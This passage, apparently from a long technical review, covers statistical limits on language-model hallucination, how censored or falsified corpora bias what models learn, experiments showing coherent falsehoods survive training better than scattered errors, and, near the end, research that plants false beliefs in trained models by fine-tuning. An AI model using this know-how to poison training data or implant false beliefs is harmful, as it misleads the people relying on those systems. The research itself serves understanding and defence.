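The 20 missing birthdays are arbitrary facts: they follow no pattern, so the model can't infer them from the rest of the corpus. Systematic facts follow from rules a model can learn. For example, a model that has learned how to compare numbers can infer that 17 is less than 252,395 even if that comparison isn't in its training data. Kalai and Vempala say there is no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong.

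Models also get some questions wrong for reasons other than missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in each of ten trials. The training data contained everything the model needed, but the model reads the word as four tokens instead of eight letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word and counted correctly.

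The titles of published articles are arbitrary, but most appear many times, in indexes and on their authors' web pages. Their missing mass is therefore low, and the bound doesn't imply that a model must invent references. Models have invented them anyway. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model with limited capacity may not retain everything in its corpus, so an invented reference is poor evidence that the corpus lacked the real one.

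How well a model can fill in a fact that its corpus omits depends on how far the rest of the text constrains that fact. Many historical facts are partly systematic. For example, a careful reader could suspect a famine from population figures. A model might therefore reconstruct most of what one corpus lacks and almost nothing of what another lacks, even if both have a missing mass of 20%.

### Discoveries among unseen statements

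Kalai and Vempala assume that, once a model has seen its corpus, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Since true statements are rare, a model could then say something both new and true only by extraordinary luck. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that this would make scientific discovery nearly impossible. They instead divide unseen statements into two groups. One is a small frontier of candidates that the corpus makes plausible but doesn't prove or disprove, each with a probability between α and β of being true. The other is a vast number of arbitrary statements, nearly all false.

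A model that draws on the frontier will produce both discoveries and false claims. Let γ be the average probability that a frontier statement is true, counting each statement in proportion to how often the model produces it. The expected ratio of discoveries to false claims is then

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

The model produces one false claim for every discovery if γ is 0.5, and four if γ is 0.2. Sticking to the safest candidates improves the ratio, but limits the model to claims that were already close to established.

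Uzunoglu and colleagues also tie the share of discoveries in a model's output to the monofact rate. Ignoring calibration and sampling error, that share is at most β times the monofact rate and at least α(1 − ρ) times it, where ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that come from outside the frontier. For example, if the monofact rate is 20%, α is 0.1, and β and ρ are both 0.5, discoveries make up between 1% and 10% of the output. These values are invented, and Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate in practice.

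To test whether a higher monofact rate leads to more discoveries, researchers trained two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to propose new materials. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database. The test materials first appeared in the September 2025 copy, after both models' knowledge cutoffs. For each test material, the model received its chemical elements, the desired properties and a description of the crystal structure with the atoms' identities removed, and had to name the exact formula.

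In this experiment a monofact was a set of elements that occurred only once in the training data. Uzunoglu and colleagues varied the share of such examples from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points, keeping the number of examples the same. They trained each model on 10,000 examples, repeating this with three separate samples, and then on 4,000 more that came with written reasoning from Claude Opus 5. For both models, discoveries increased with the monofact rate. For gpt-oss-20b, the percentages of test materials that it named correctly in at least one of 16 attempts were:

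| Input | No monofacts | 50% monofacts | 100% monofacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With crystal structure | 21.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Without crystal structure | 13.9% | 15.3% | 20.6% |

Most of the gain came in the upper half of the range. The gain was about the same with and without the crystal structure, so clues in the structure don't explain it. The variety of the training data doesn't explain it either, because discoveries still increased when every training set contained 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 sets of elements. When the team trained the model three or five times on the same second-stage examples, its calibration error grew with the monofact rate and discoveries no longer increased, as the theory predicts.

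The gene-regulation experiment used laboratory measurements of how strongly 200-letter stretches of DNA activate a gene in three human cell lines. The model received a sequence and a target change in activity, and had to propose the position and new letters of the single edit that produced that change. A training sequence counted as a monofact if no other sequence in the set overlapped with it by more than 150 letters. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained the models on three samples of 20,000 examples, then on a separate set of 4,000, and tested them on randomly held-out examples. Again, both models made more discoveries as the monofact rate rose, whether they had one attempt or 16. But training on DNA alone did little for materials discovery, where success rates were much lower and didn't depend on the monofact rate.

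These experiments are better evidence that rare examples help than that the formula is right. With no monofacts and little calibration error, the theoretical maximum would be close to zero, yet gpt-oss-20b found a fifth of the materials. Having 16 attempts helped, and what the model had learned about chemistry in pretraining presumably helped too. The experiment also counts monofacts differently from the theory. If two compounds of iron and oxygen each appear once, they are two monofacts in the theory but none in the experiment, because they contain the same elements.

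On held-back materials from the 2024 copy of the database, gpt-oss-20b produced more discoveries as the monofact rate rose but also, as predicted, more false formulas. On the 2025 materials, 98 to 99% of its output was new at every monofact rate, and a higher rate replaced some of the false formulas with correct ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to a change in the kinds of material in the database, since the theory covers only new statements from the same source as the training data.

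These tests count a discovery only when the model reproduces the recorded answer, so they may miss other valid materials. They also cover narrow tasks where the form of the answer is known. Researchers have used vintage models, which are trained only on old text, to study the harder question of whether such a model could reach later discoveries.

### Where the assumptions fail

The theorems treat the corpus as a random sample from a source that contains only true statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, explain that a "fact" in this framework is anything the source might contain. If the source is Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain counts as a hallucination. If the source is a controlled press that reports good harvests throughout a famine, a model would be hallucinating by this definition if it correctly inferred the famine, but not if it repeated the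 false harvest figures.

Good-Turing can't detect that kind of omission either. It uses the number of statements that appear only once to estimate how often more text from the same source would contain something new. If censors delete every mention of the famine before publication, more text from the same newspapers won't mention it, and the estimate won't reflect the deletion. Repetition can also make a censored corpus look complete. If every approved report appears in five newspapers, no statement appears only once, and the estimated missing mass is zero.

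Kalai and Vempala say that they could drop the assumption that the training text is true, but would need more notation. That is reasonable for a minimum error rate, which false training text would be unlikely to lower. But the minimum doesn't show how many errors the false text adds, or which ones.

Calibration is a fair assumption for base models and a weaker one after post-training, which often reduces it. Das and Srivastava show that even an uncalibrated model can't avoid hallucination altogether if it ever says anything new and every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. If it is also the case that at most one unseen statement in a thousand is true, then with at least 95% probability, at least 98% of the model's new output is false, however badly calibrated the model is and however large its corpus.

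Das and Srivastava tested the connection on very simple models that predict each word from the few before it, trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The more often a model produced text that wasn't in the training data, the more of its output human and machine judges rejected. But the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true, so this is weak evidence about factual errors in modern models. Das and Srivastava also note that feedback on a model's output could reduce hallucination without stopping the model from saying new things. A chemist who tests each material a model proposes provides this kind of feedback.

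The theorems also need false statements to greatly outnumber true ones. That holds for birthdays, but not for a question such as "Was there a famine in 1932?", which has one right and one wrong answer. The term $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is then 1, and the inequality guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions. With two options, the model's error rate is at least the lowest error rate that the same type of model could achieve on the is-it-valid test with any parameters. This bound depends on how capable that type of model is, rather than on how many facts appear once.

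### Abstaining and looking things up

A complete system can still avoid stating falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues describe one that would never hallucinate. It has a calculator and a database of answers to a fixed list of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and it says "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and Vempala also warn that their bound doesn't prove hallucination is inevitable. They say post-training can reduce it, while making the model somewhat less calibrated.

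They also see a reason to let a model consult a database of facts when it writes, even one drawn entirely from its training corpus, because the model may not have retained the facts in it. There is no clear statistical reason for a model to make errors when it summarises a document it has been given, since a checker could compare the summary with the document and reject any mistakes.

Search may not help a model that miscounts letters, and it can't supply a fact that isn't in the documents it covers. When a search finds nothing useful, training on tests that give no credit for abstaining still encourages a model to guess.

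## What theory says about systematic distortion

The minimum error rates for missing facts assume that the corpus is an honest sample. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers have worked out what anyone can conclude when someone chose which data to release or falsified some of it. Their strongest results apply even to a perfect learner, because the obstacle is in the data.

### Two countries with the same newspapers

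Two hypothetical countries each have 1,000 farming districts with a grain quota to meet. In the honest country, 900 districts met the quota, 100 missed it, and the newspapers report every result correctly. In the dishonest country, 500 districts met it, but 400 of the 500 that missed it reported success anyway. Readers in both countries see 900 reports of success and 100 of failure.

If the reports also match in every other detail, models trained on the two countries' newspapers will be identical. They will give the same account of both harvests, which must be wrong about at least one. Statisticians say that such data do not identify the true number of successes. Reports from a million districts in the same proportions would be no better than reports from a thousand, because they would only give a more precise figure for the share of reports that claim success. The newspaper reader whose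 censors adjusted the birth figures to match the harvest had the same problem.

The model can still be perfectly calibrated to its text. If we ask for the probability that a randomly chosen district met its quota, its answer should be 90%, because that is how often the newspapers report success. The theorems of Kalai and colleagues concern this kind of calibration, which an auditor could confirm without knowing what happened in any district.

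In the dishonest country, a model that always assigns a probability of 90% is poorly calibrated to the world. Its Brier score is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always assigning 50%.

| Probability given for every district | Brier score, honest country | Brier score, dishonest country |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

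No answer is best in both countries. Someone who thought the two equally likely should say 70%, which gives the lowest average score, 0.21. But they can't learn from the newspapers how likely each country is. Developers often correct a model's confidence by testing it on questions with known answers, but that wouldn't help if the answer key came from the same newspapers.

### Bounds on what a censor removed

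Readers are better off when censors only delete reports than when they falsify them, provided the readers know how much is missing. Suppose censors let through 60% of all district reports, and 90% of those are favourable. Published favourable reports then make up 54% of the total. The true favourable share must lie between 54%, if every suppressed report was unfavourable, and 94%, if every one was favourable. Readers can't narrow that range without further assumptions.

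Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, derived this kind of bound from a simple identity:

$$P(F) = P(F \mid \text{published})\,P(\text{published}) + P(F \mid \text{suppressed})\,P(\text{suppressed})$$

$F$ stands for "the report is favourable". The reader knows every term except $P(F \mid \text{suppressed})$, which can be anything from 0 to 1, so the width of the interval for $P(F)$ always equals the share of reports that are suppressed.

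Manski's own example was a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Researchers interviewed 106 men in December 1985 and looked for them again six months later. They found 64, of whom 21 now had homes. Any number of the 42 missing men might also have had homes, so the share with homes was between 20% and 59%. Interviewing more men would make both ends of that interval more precise, but only finding more of the missing men would bring them closer together.

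The Minneapolis researchers knew how many men they had failed to find, but readers of a censored press often don't know how many reports the censors suppressed. If only 20% of reports survived and 90% of those were favourable, the favourable share of all reports could be anywhere from 18% to 98%.

To get a narrower interval, a reader has to assume something about the suppressed reports. The strongest assumption is that they resemble the published ones, which makes the answer exactly 90%. Statisticians call a version of this "missing at random", and researchers rely on something like it whenever they drop incomplete records and analyse the rest. It fails when the content of a record affects whether anyone sees it. *Partial Identification under MNAR Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) cites a study of earnings surveys in which people with very low or very high earnings were the most likely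 not to answer. The assumption also fails when a censor removes reports because they contain bad news. *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) points out that the published reports can never refute the assumption, because they contain no information about the suppressed ones.

A more cautious reader could assume only that the suppressed reports are no more favourable than the published ones. This assumption lowers the top of the interval from 94% to 90%. It seems safe when a government wants to look successful, but one that is asking for foreign aid or hiding a military stockpile might suppress good news.

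It also helps to find something that affects the censorship but not the harvest. Suppose the figures above come from a strict censor's office, while a laxer office passes 80% of the reports it receives, of which 60% are favourable. The lax office's interval runs from 48% to 68%. If the government assigned districts to the two offices by lot, the true favourable share should be about the same in both. That share must then lie where the intervals overlap, between 54% and 68%. The assumption of equal shares would be wrong if the lax office handled a region with worse soil. Unlike the missing-at-random assumption, it can sometimes be refuted, because intervals that didn't overlap would show it was false.

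Under Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility, a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger. He recommends reporting the wide interval before adding assumptions, so that people who disagree about the assumptions can see what they all have to accept.

All these intervals assume that the published reports are true. If up to a tenth of them falsely claim success, the bottom of the original interval drops from 54% to 48%. Horowitz and Manski derived general bounds for data with errors in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, and they too argue that estimating an interval is more natural than insisting on a single number.

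### How much error a few false reports can force

A falsifier who controls only a small part of the data can still put a floor under a learner's error rate. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner that has to find a rule for sorting things into two classes, such as villages that starved and villages that didn't. It learns from labelled examples, but with probability β an adversary replaces an example with anything it likes. To guarantee an error rate below ε on genuine examples, the learner needs

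$$\beta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

If an adversary controls a fraction β of the training examples, no learner can guarantee an error rate below β/(1−β). For example, if the adversary controls 5% of the examples, this limit is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%.

The proof again uses two countries. In both, the steppe villages starved and the coastal villages didn't. In the hill-famine country, the hill villages also starved but the river villages didn't. In the river-famine country, the reverse was true. Suppose 1 in 19 genuine reports of starvation in the hill-famine country concerns a hill village and the rest concern steppe villages. The adversary replaces 5% of the reports with false ones about river villages. Of the reports the learner now sees, 90% are about steppe villages, 5% about hill villages and 5% about river villages.

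In the river-famine country, 1 in 19 genuine reports concerns a river village, and the adversary adds false reports about hill villages to produce exactly the same mixture. It does the same with the reports of spared villages. The learner can't tell which country it is in, so it has to guess, and a wrong guess misclassifies 1 in 19 (5.3%) of the starving villages. Deciding that both hill and river villages starved doesn't help, because that misclassifies 1 in 19 of the spared villages.

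This result holds for any algorithm and any number of examples, under three conditions. First, the rules that the learner considers possible must include a pair that conflict in this way, as most interesting sets of rules do. Second, the learner must be able to handle any mixture of villages, so the proof can use a difficult one. Third, the adversary must know both the truth and the learner's current state, and be able to replace whole examples, not just their labels. A real propaganda office is less capable than this adversary, so the floor limits what anyone can guarantee but doesn't predict how a particular model will perform.

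Kearns and Li also show that the damage is limited when the number of possible rules is finite. With enough examples, a learner that picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them will very probably have an error rate below ε if the corruption rate β is less than ε/4. So 5% corruption needn't cause much more than 20% error, although finding the best rule may take an impractical amount of computing.

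A falsifier can also concentrate on one subject, and then a low average error rate hides the damage, as with the history test that had only twenty questions on the famine. If 1% of a corpus concerns a famine, an office can falsify all of that material and corrupt only 1% of the text.

Random mistakes are much less harmful. Angluin and Laird modelled a process in which each label has the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Suppose a clerk mislabels 40% of reports at random. Out of 1,000 reports about the same village, about 600 will have the right label, so the majority label is almost certain to be correct. With ten reports it often won't be. The learner needs more reports as the error rate approaches 50%, and roughly a hundred times as many at 49% as at 40%. At 50%, each label is a coin toss and no amount of data will help, as the textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence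 of Noise* explains.

Averaging works for the clerk's reports because the learner sees examples of both classes. Someone who learns from text seldom does, since newspapers mostly print claims as true and seldom list claims they label false. Kearns and Li prove that if a learner sees only positive examples, the same limit of ε/(1+ε) applies to random errors as to an adversary's. Suppose the learner receives only a list of starving villages, and some entries are random villages that did not starve. If only the river villages were spared, every false entry will be a river village, just as an adversary would have chosen.

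Unlike a model that must classify everything, a model that writes text can keep to safe subjects. In *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*, Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025) study a game in which an adversary secretly picks one set of valid sentences from a known list of possible sets. The adversary then reveals an endless series of example sentences, one at a time, and the generator wins if it eventually produces only new, valid sentences. They prove that a generator can win with every such list if the share of false examples shrinks towards zero over time. If the share stays constant, however small, then for some lists no generator can win. Omitting valid sentences does much less harm, since the generator can still win as long as infinitely many remain.

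A generator could win this game for English by producing only "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on. If it must also cover a reasonable fraction of the valid sentences, an endless supply of false examples can defeat it, however rare they become. *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (Li and Zhang, 2026) shows that if the generator must succeed by a deadline that doesn't depend on the order of the examples, a single false sentence can make an otherwise winnable game impossible. Nobody trains real models this way, but the results suggest that a model can avoid saying false things about a falsified subject more easily than it can say true ones.

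### Many judges, one body of evidence

Asking several judges is a common way to reduce error. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, showed that if judges err independently and each is right more than half the time, the accuracy of a majority vote approaches 100% as the number of judges grows. A majority vote of 101 independent judges, each 62% accurate, would be right more than 99% of the time.

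Jurors in a trial don't err independently, because they all see the same evidence. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene and every juror finds it convincing. Now suppose you know that a different defendant is guilty, and you hear that the first ten jurors voted to acquit. You would expect the eleventh to acquit too, because the evidence seems to be misleading. In Condorcet's model, knowing the first ten votes wouldn't change your prediction of the eleventh.

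Dietrich and List therefore assume that jurors err independently only in how they interpret the evidence. They prove that as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence points to the truth. Suppose it misleads in 20% of cases and each judge reads it correctly 70% of the time. A single judge is right after reading good evidence correctly or misleading evidence incorrectly:

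$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$$

A majority of eleven such judges is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 80% of the time. A larger group can't do better. Adding judges removes mistakes in interpreting the evidence, including the lucky mistakes that lead a single judge to the right answer when the evidence is misleading.

Unanimity doesn't help either. If guilt and innocence were equally likely before the trial, a unanimous guilty verdict from ten million of these judges would justify only 80% confidence in guilt, so a court that required 95% could never convict.

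Models trained on the same newspapers are in much the same position as these jurors. So is a single model that answers the same question a hundred times, with the most common answer chosen. Combining answers can remove random errors in interpreting the newspapers, but not errors in the newspapers themselves.

Shared evidence doesn't always limit how accurate a majority can be. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that a large majority fails only in cases where the shared influence makes each judge more likely to be wrong than right. In the example, judges are right only 30% of the time when the evidence misleads. If they were still right 55% of the time in those cases, a large enough majority would almost always be right.

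Different models share some of their errors and not others. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, represent each model's error as the result of a common factor and a separate random one. For models that are all equally accurate and equally correlated, they prove that even the best possible way of combining an unlimited number of answers leaves an error rate of

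$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

Here α is the accuracy of one model, ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores that determine the errors, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each model is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.5, the combined error rate can't fall below about 12%. Real models share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a majority of nine models was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% expected if their errors were independent.

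### What can lift these limits

A small amount of independent data can outweigh any quantity of controlled text. Suppose an inspector visits 20 randomly chosen districts and finds that 11 met their quotas. That result is about 3,000 times as likely in the dishonest country as in the honest one, so it would convince almost anyone that the country is dishonest, even against a million newspaper reports. This works only if the inspector chooses the districts. If officials choose them, the visits are as controlled as the newspapers. Dietrich and List similarly note that Condorcet's jury result holds again if each additional juror brings an independent piece of evidence.

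A reader who knows how the data were selected or falsified can also recover the truth, without any new data about the harvest. In the dishonest country, officials concealed 80% of failures. A reader who knew this could work out that the 10% of districts reporting failure were a fifth of those that had failed, so half of all districts had failed. But the correction is sensitive to errors in the assumed concealment rate. A reader who believed that officials concealed only 60% of failures would calculate a failure rate of 25%.

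The remaining possibility is structure: facts or rules that limit which accounts could be true. If grain travels by rail and the newspapers also print the number of wagons loaded, 500 successful harvests should fill fewer wagons than 900. The two countries' newspapers would then differ, and a reader who knew how much grain a wagon holds could tell the countries apart. Structure can also remove Kearns and Li's floor. If the learner knew that hill and river villages have the same weather and always fare alike, neither of the countries in the proof would be possible. Mehrotra and colleagues show that if the adversary has to present simpler sentences before harder ones, a generator can again cover a reasonable fraction of the valid sentences, despite endless but increasingly rare false examples.

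The structure of the data stops helping if the officials also adjust the wagon counts to match their false figures. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports similar evidence from training experiments on mathematical text, in which models filtered out consistent falsehoods less easily than scattered errors.

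## Experiments on which errors training filters out

When a corpus gives both true and false answers to the same question, a model has to divide its probability between them. The theorems on malicious errors don't predict the split when truth and falsehood are equally common. Konstantin Krestnikov tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, an unreviewed preprint first posted in March 2026 and since revised. The largest of his main set of models gave the truth somewhat more probability than its share of the text when the errors were scattered. With one exception, his models did not do so when the errors followed a single consistent rule.

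### A corpus that is half wrong

Krestnikov trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, from scratch. The main training corpus contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each given once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The models were trained on nothing else, so they had no other source for the right answer.

One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. The correct answer is 2x + 15. In the corpus with scattered errors, the wrong solution contains an arbitrary slip and might end in 2x + 11. In the corpus with a coherent falsehood, every wrong solution to this type of problem uses the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, which gives 2x + 5 here.

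Pair accuracy is the percentage of problems on which a model gives the correct solution more probability than one wrong solution. This measure is misleading when a problem has several possible wrong answers. Suppose half the solutions in the corpus are correct and the rest are split equally among four wrong answers. A model that merely copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 12.5%. Its pair accuracy is 100%, although it doesn't favour correct answers beyond their frequency in the corpus.

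To avoid this, Krestnikov compares the correct answer with all the wrong answers that the error generator can produce:

$$\text{summed share} = \frac{P(c)}{P(c) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(f_i)}$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability the model gives the correct answer, and $P(f_1)$ to $P(f_n)$ are the probabilities it gives the $n$ wrong ones. The frequency-copying model scores 0.5/(0.5 + 4 × 0.125), or 50%. A higher score means that the trained model favors the correct answer more than its share of the corpus would predict.

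A score below 50% is harder to interpret, because a model that is bad at algebra also puts probability on wrong answers. Krestnikov checked this by training models on a related corpus with no false solutions, where a perfect score is 100%. The model with 86 million parameters scored 99.7%, but the one with 3.5 million scored 64.1%.

| Parameters | Scattered errors, main corpus | Scattered errors, second corpus | Coherent falsehood, second corpus |
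|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

On the main corpus, only the largest of these models favoured the truth, with a summed share of 59.0%. Its pair accuracy was 87.4%, which overstates its advantage over chance about fourfold.

In the second corpus, each problem appeared only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution. There the preference was already clear at 12 million parameters, so 86 million isn't a general threshold. In a third set of experiments, which tested models on new problems, a model of that size scored 45.5%, and only models with over 400 million parameters scored clearly above 50%.

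Models trained on the main corpus scored between 43.5% and 48.8% against a coherent falsehood. Much of this apparent slight preference for the false rule is due to length, because the false solutions were slightly shorter. A model calculates a text's probability by multiplying the probabilities of the text's tokens, so shorter texts tend to get a higher total. When both solutions had the same length, the scores were between 46.7% and 49.3%. Neither set of scores is evidence that training filtered out the false rule.

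### When errors outnumber truths

Krestnikov also gave each problem two or four scattered errors for every correct solution. A model that copied these frequencies would assign the correct solution a probability of 33.3% or 20%. The 86-million-parameter models assigned it 44.9% and 36.1%, or 40.9% and 31.4% when he compared only solutions of equal length. The correct solution was therefore more probable than its frequency in the training data would predict, but still less probable than the wrong answers combined.

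Coherent falsehoods gained much more from being in the majority. When half the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model preferred the correct solution in 47.2% of pairs. This fell to 27.8% when the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, and to 9.6% when it supplied 80%. (Pair accuracy is a fair test here because each problem has only one false answer.)

### The compression explanation

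The preprint's title refers to the explanation that training favours whatever a model can represent most compactly, which Krestnikov no longer claims to have shown. One correct rule covers thousands of solutions, while a model has to store each scattered error separately. If this explanation is right, training should favour the truth over scattered errors but not over an equally simple false rule.

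His first evidence came from corpora with several false rules for each type of problem. A random choice determined which rule applied to each problem, so every extra rule made the falsehoods harder to compress. Pair accuracy rose as the theory predicted:

| False rules per problem type | Pair accuracy | Summed share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 77.6% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 82.8% | 41.8% |
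| 5 | 84.8% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 88.3% | 38.7% |

But every extra rule also divides the false half of the corpus among more answers. With two rules, a model that matches the corpus frequencies gives the truth 50% and each false answer 25%, so the truth beats each false answer in a paired comparison. The summed share fell, probably because these were very small models and a longer list of wrong answers includes more of the probability they misplace.

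A second experiment used false systems of four increasing lengths and had the same problem. In the largest models, the score against the one error in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, while the summed share fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. Krestnikov withdrew the claims that depended on these rises and now treats compression as the motivation for the work.

The shortest system in that second experiment, a single false rule, was the exception to the main result. Given a choice between the truth and this rule, models of every size gave the truth more than half the probability, from 62.6% at 3.5 million parameters to 55.6% at 86 million. The solutions were almost equal in length, so length can't be the reason. The false rule may have been harder to learn than the correct one, which would fit with the truth's advantage shrinking in larger models. Consistency therefore doesn't guarantee that a false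 rule will do as well as the truth.

### Errors a model can predict

A later experiment tests more directly whether it matters that a model can predict the error. In one corpus, each problem appeared with a randomly chosen wrong answer. In the other, a digit calculated from the problem selected one of ten fixed adjustments, so a model could learn which wrong answer to expect. Krestnikov scored both against the same list of possible wrong answers, in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters.

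The truth's summed share was about 55% when the errors were random and about 43% when they were predictable. When the table depended on two or three digits, the models learned the pattern less well, and the truth's share rose to about 50%.

These models still gave the truth about twice as much probability as the particular error that the table selected, so they hadn't switched to the false answer. With the truth's summed share at 43%, that ratio would leave over a third of the probability on other wrong answers. Some of the fall below 50% may therefore reflect uncertainty about the arithmetic. The two corpora also contained different problems, which makes the exact size of the difference less reliable. The safer conclusion is that the truth's advantage over random errors disappeared when the model could predict the errors.

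In the first version of the preprint, Krestnikov tried to expose a false rule by adding observations that contradicted it. The rule a × b = a(b − 1) predicts 40 items for 10 × 5, but the text then reports a count of 50. Even when half the problems included such a count, the model's pair accuracy on ordinary problems stayed near 49%. The false rule always falls short by *a*, so Krestnikov thinks the model learned the discrepancy as one more rule.

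Problems that made one calculation depend on another were more effective, raising pair accuracy against a coherent falsehood from 47.2% to 70.9% in the smallest models and from 51.4% to 60.5% in the largest. Krestnikov didn't measure the summed share in this case. Still, the result resembles the railway wagon example, because in both a false account is easier to detect when it has to agree with something else.

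### The Wikipedia test

To test whether the contrast extends beyond mathematics, Krestnikov trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs in which he had replaced people, places, dates and other details. When each paragraph had only one possible false version, pair accuracy was between 45.9% and 48.7%. As in mathematics, the models did not favor the truth over a consistent substitution.

With random substitutions, pair accuracy was about 70%, but this figure can mislead in the same way, because a detail has thousands of possible replacements. Krestnikov then tried the summed share on paragraphs with one replaced detail and an average of 2,764 possible false versions. Models trained on unaltered Wikipedia should have scored close to 100%, but they scored no more than 5.6%. The test therefore can't show whether training filters scattered factual errors out of ordinary prose.

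### Other accounts of how models favour the truth

A model can give more accurate answers than its sources without having a preference for truth. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional facts and simulated experts who were each right about some facts and wrong about others, in different mixtures. They trained GPT-2, an older language model, on paragraphs by these experts. With 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly if it always gave its most probable answer. When it picked answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

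This worked because the experts' errors were independent. The 20% who knew a fact all gave the same answer, while the other 80% spread their guesses over many wrong ones, so the true answer was usually the most common. This effect makes pair accuracy a bad test of preference, but it is useful when the goal is just a correct answer. *Transcendence* (2024) proves a similar result for a single source that makes random mistakes. Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so the most common answer may be a misconception.

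There is also evidence that patterned errors do more damage than random ones. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes small models that learned to add longer and longer numbers by training on their own answers. They still performed well when up to 80% of the answers to the newest, 19-digit sums were replaced with random numbers. Dropped digits and digits that were off by one did more harm than random answers, and the models' own mistakes did more harm than random answers at the same error rate. The models also had many correct examples of shorter sums, so these experiments didn't test truth against an equally common falsehood.

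Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer a different account. They propose that true statements tend to appear near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones, so a model that can distinguish the two kinds of passage will predict the next statement better. They trained a very simple transformer on pairs of statements that were either both correct or both random, with 99% of the pairs correct. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but took about 7,500 to develop an internal signal that separated true pairs from false ones. It then became less confident in the memorised answer when the preceding statement was false.

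A larger model, Llama 3 8B, behaved similarly. Putting two false sentences before a question, instead of two true ones, made the correct answer about 4.5 times less probable. Adjusting the model's internal state in the direction associated with true statements usually made the correct answer more probable again.

However, "true" in their simple model means the answer that appears most often for a given subject. If a corpus repeats a false harvest figure more often than the real one, the same mechanism should mark the false figure as true. Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is also fairly weak. It comes from news articles in which annotators marked events as certainly having happened or certainly not having happened, but an article can accurately report that an event didn't happen, such as a cancelled meeting.

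Frequency and source can both affect which claim a model repeats. *LMEnt* found that models recall facts better when they appear more often in pretraining. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 models conflicting documents and found that they favoured claims from governments and newspapers over claims from individuals and social media. Repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse this preference. The models were given these documents along with a question, so the results don't show how they would have weighed the same sources during training.

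### From false algebra to ideology

A controlled press can repeat one account of a famine in every newspaper, while the witnesses who contradict it disagree about dates and numbers. Krestnikov's results suggest that training wouldn't filter out the official account just because it is false. If that account were also much more common than the truth, a model would probably favour it.

That is an inference, because nobody in these experiments trained a model on an ideology. Krestnikov's largest models had about 3 billion parameters and learned little except artificial mathematics. A true history may lack the advantage that correct algebra had over scattered errors, because one rule solves every algebra problem of a given type, but no rule gives the number of deaths in a particular village.

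Real propaganda may also be easier to detect than a false rule of algebra. Governments change their official line, and newspapers that follow it can contradict their own back issues. An ideology includes claims about many connected subjects, which gives a model more chances to find a conflict, as in the problems where one calculation depended on another. Modern models are also trained on far more than one country's newspapers. A more realistic test would put a consistent official history and a set of honest but error-prone witness accounts into the same corpus, then vary how often each appears.

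## Experiments that plant false beliefs and try to remove them

Krestnikov's models learned truth and falsehood together, with no earlier knowledge. Other researchers start with a trained model that already gives the right answer, then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller body of text that contradicts that answer. They can then test how far the falsehood spreads, whether the model drops it when challenged, and whether later training on the truth reverses the effects.

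These researchers often say that the model now "believes" the falsehood. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) explain in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* that they mean the model behaves as if the claim were true.

### Three tests of belief depth

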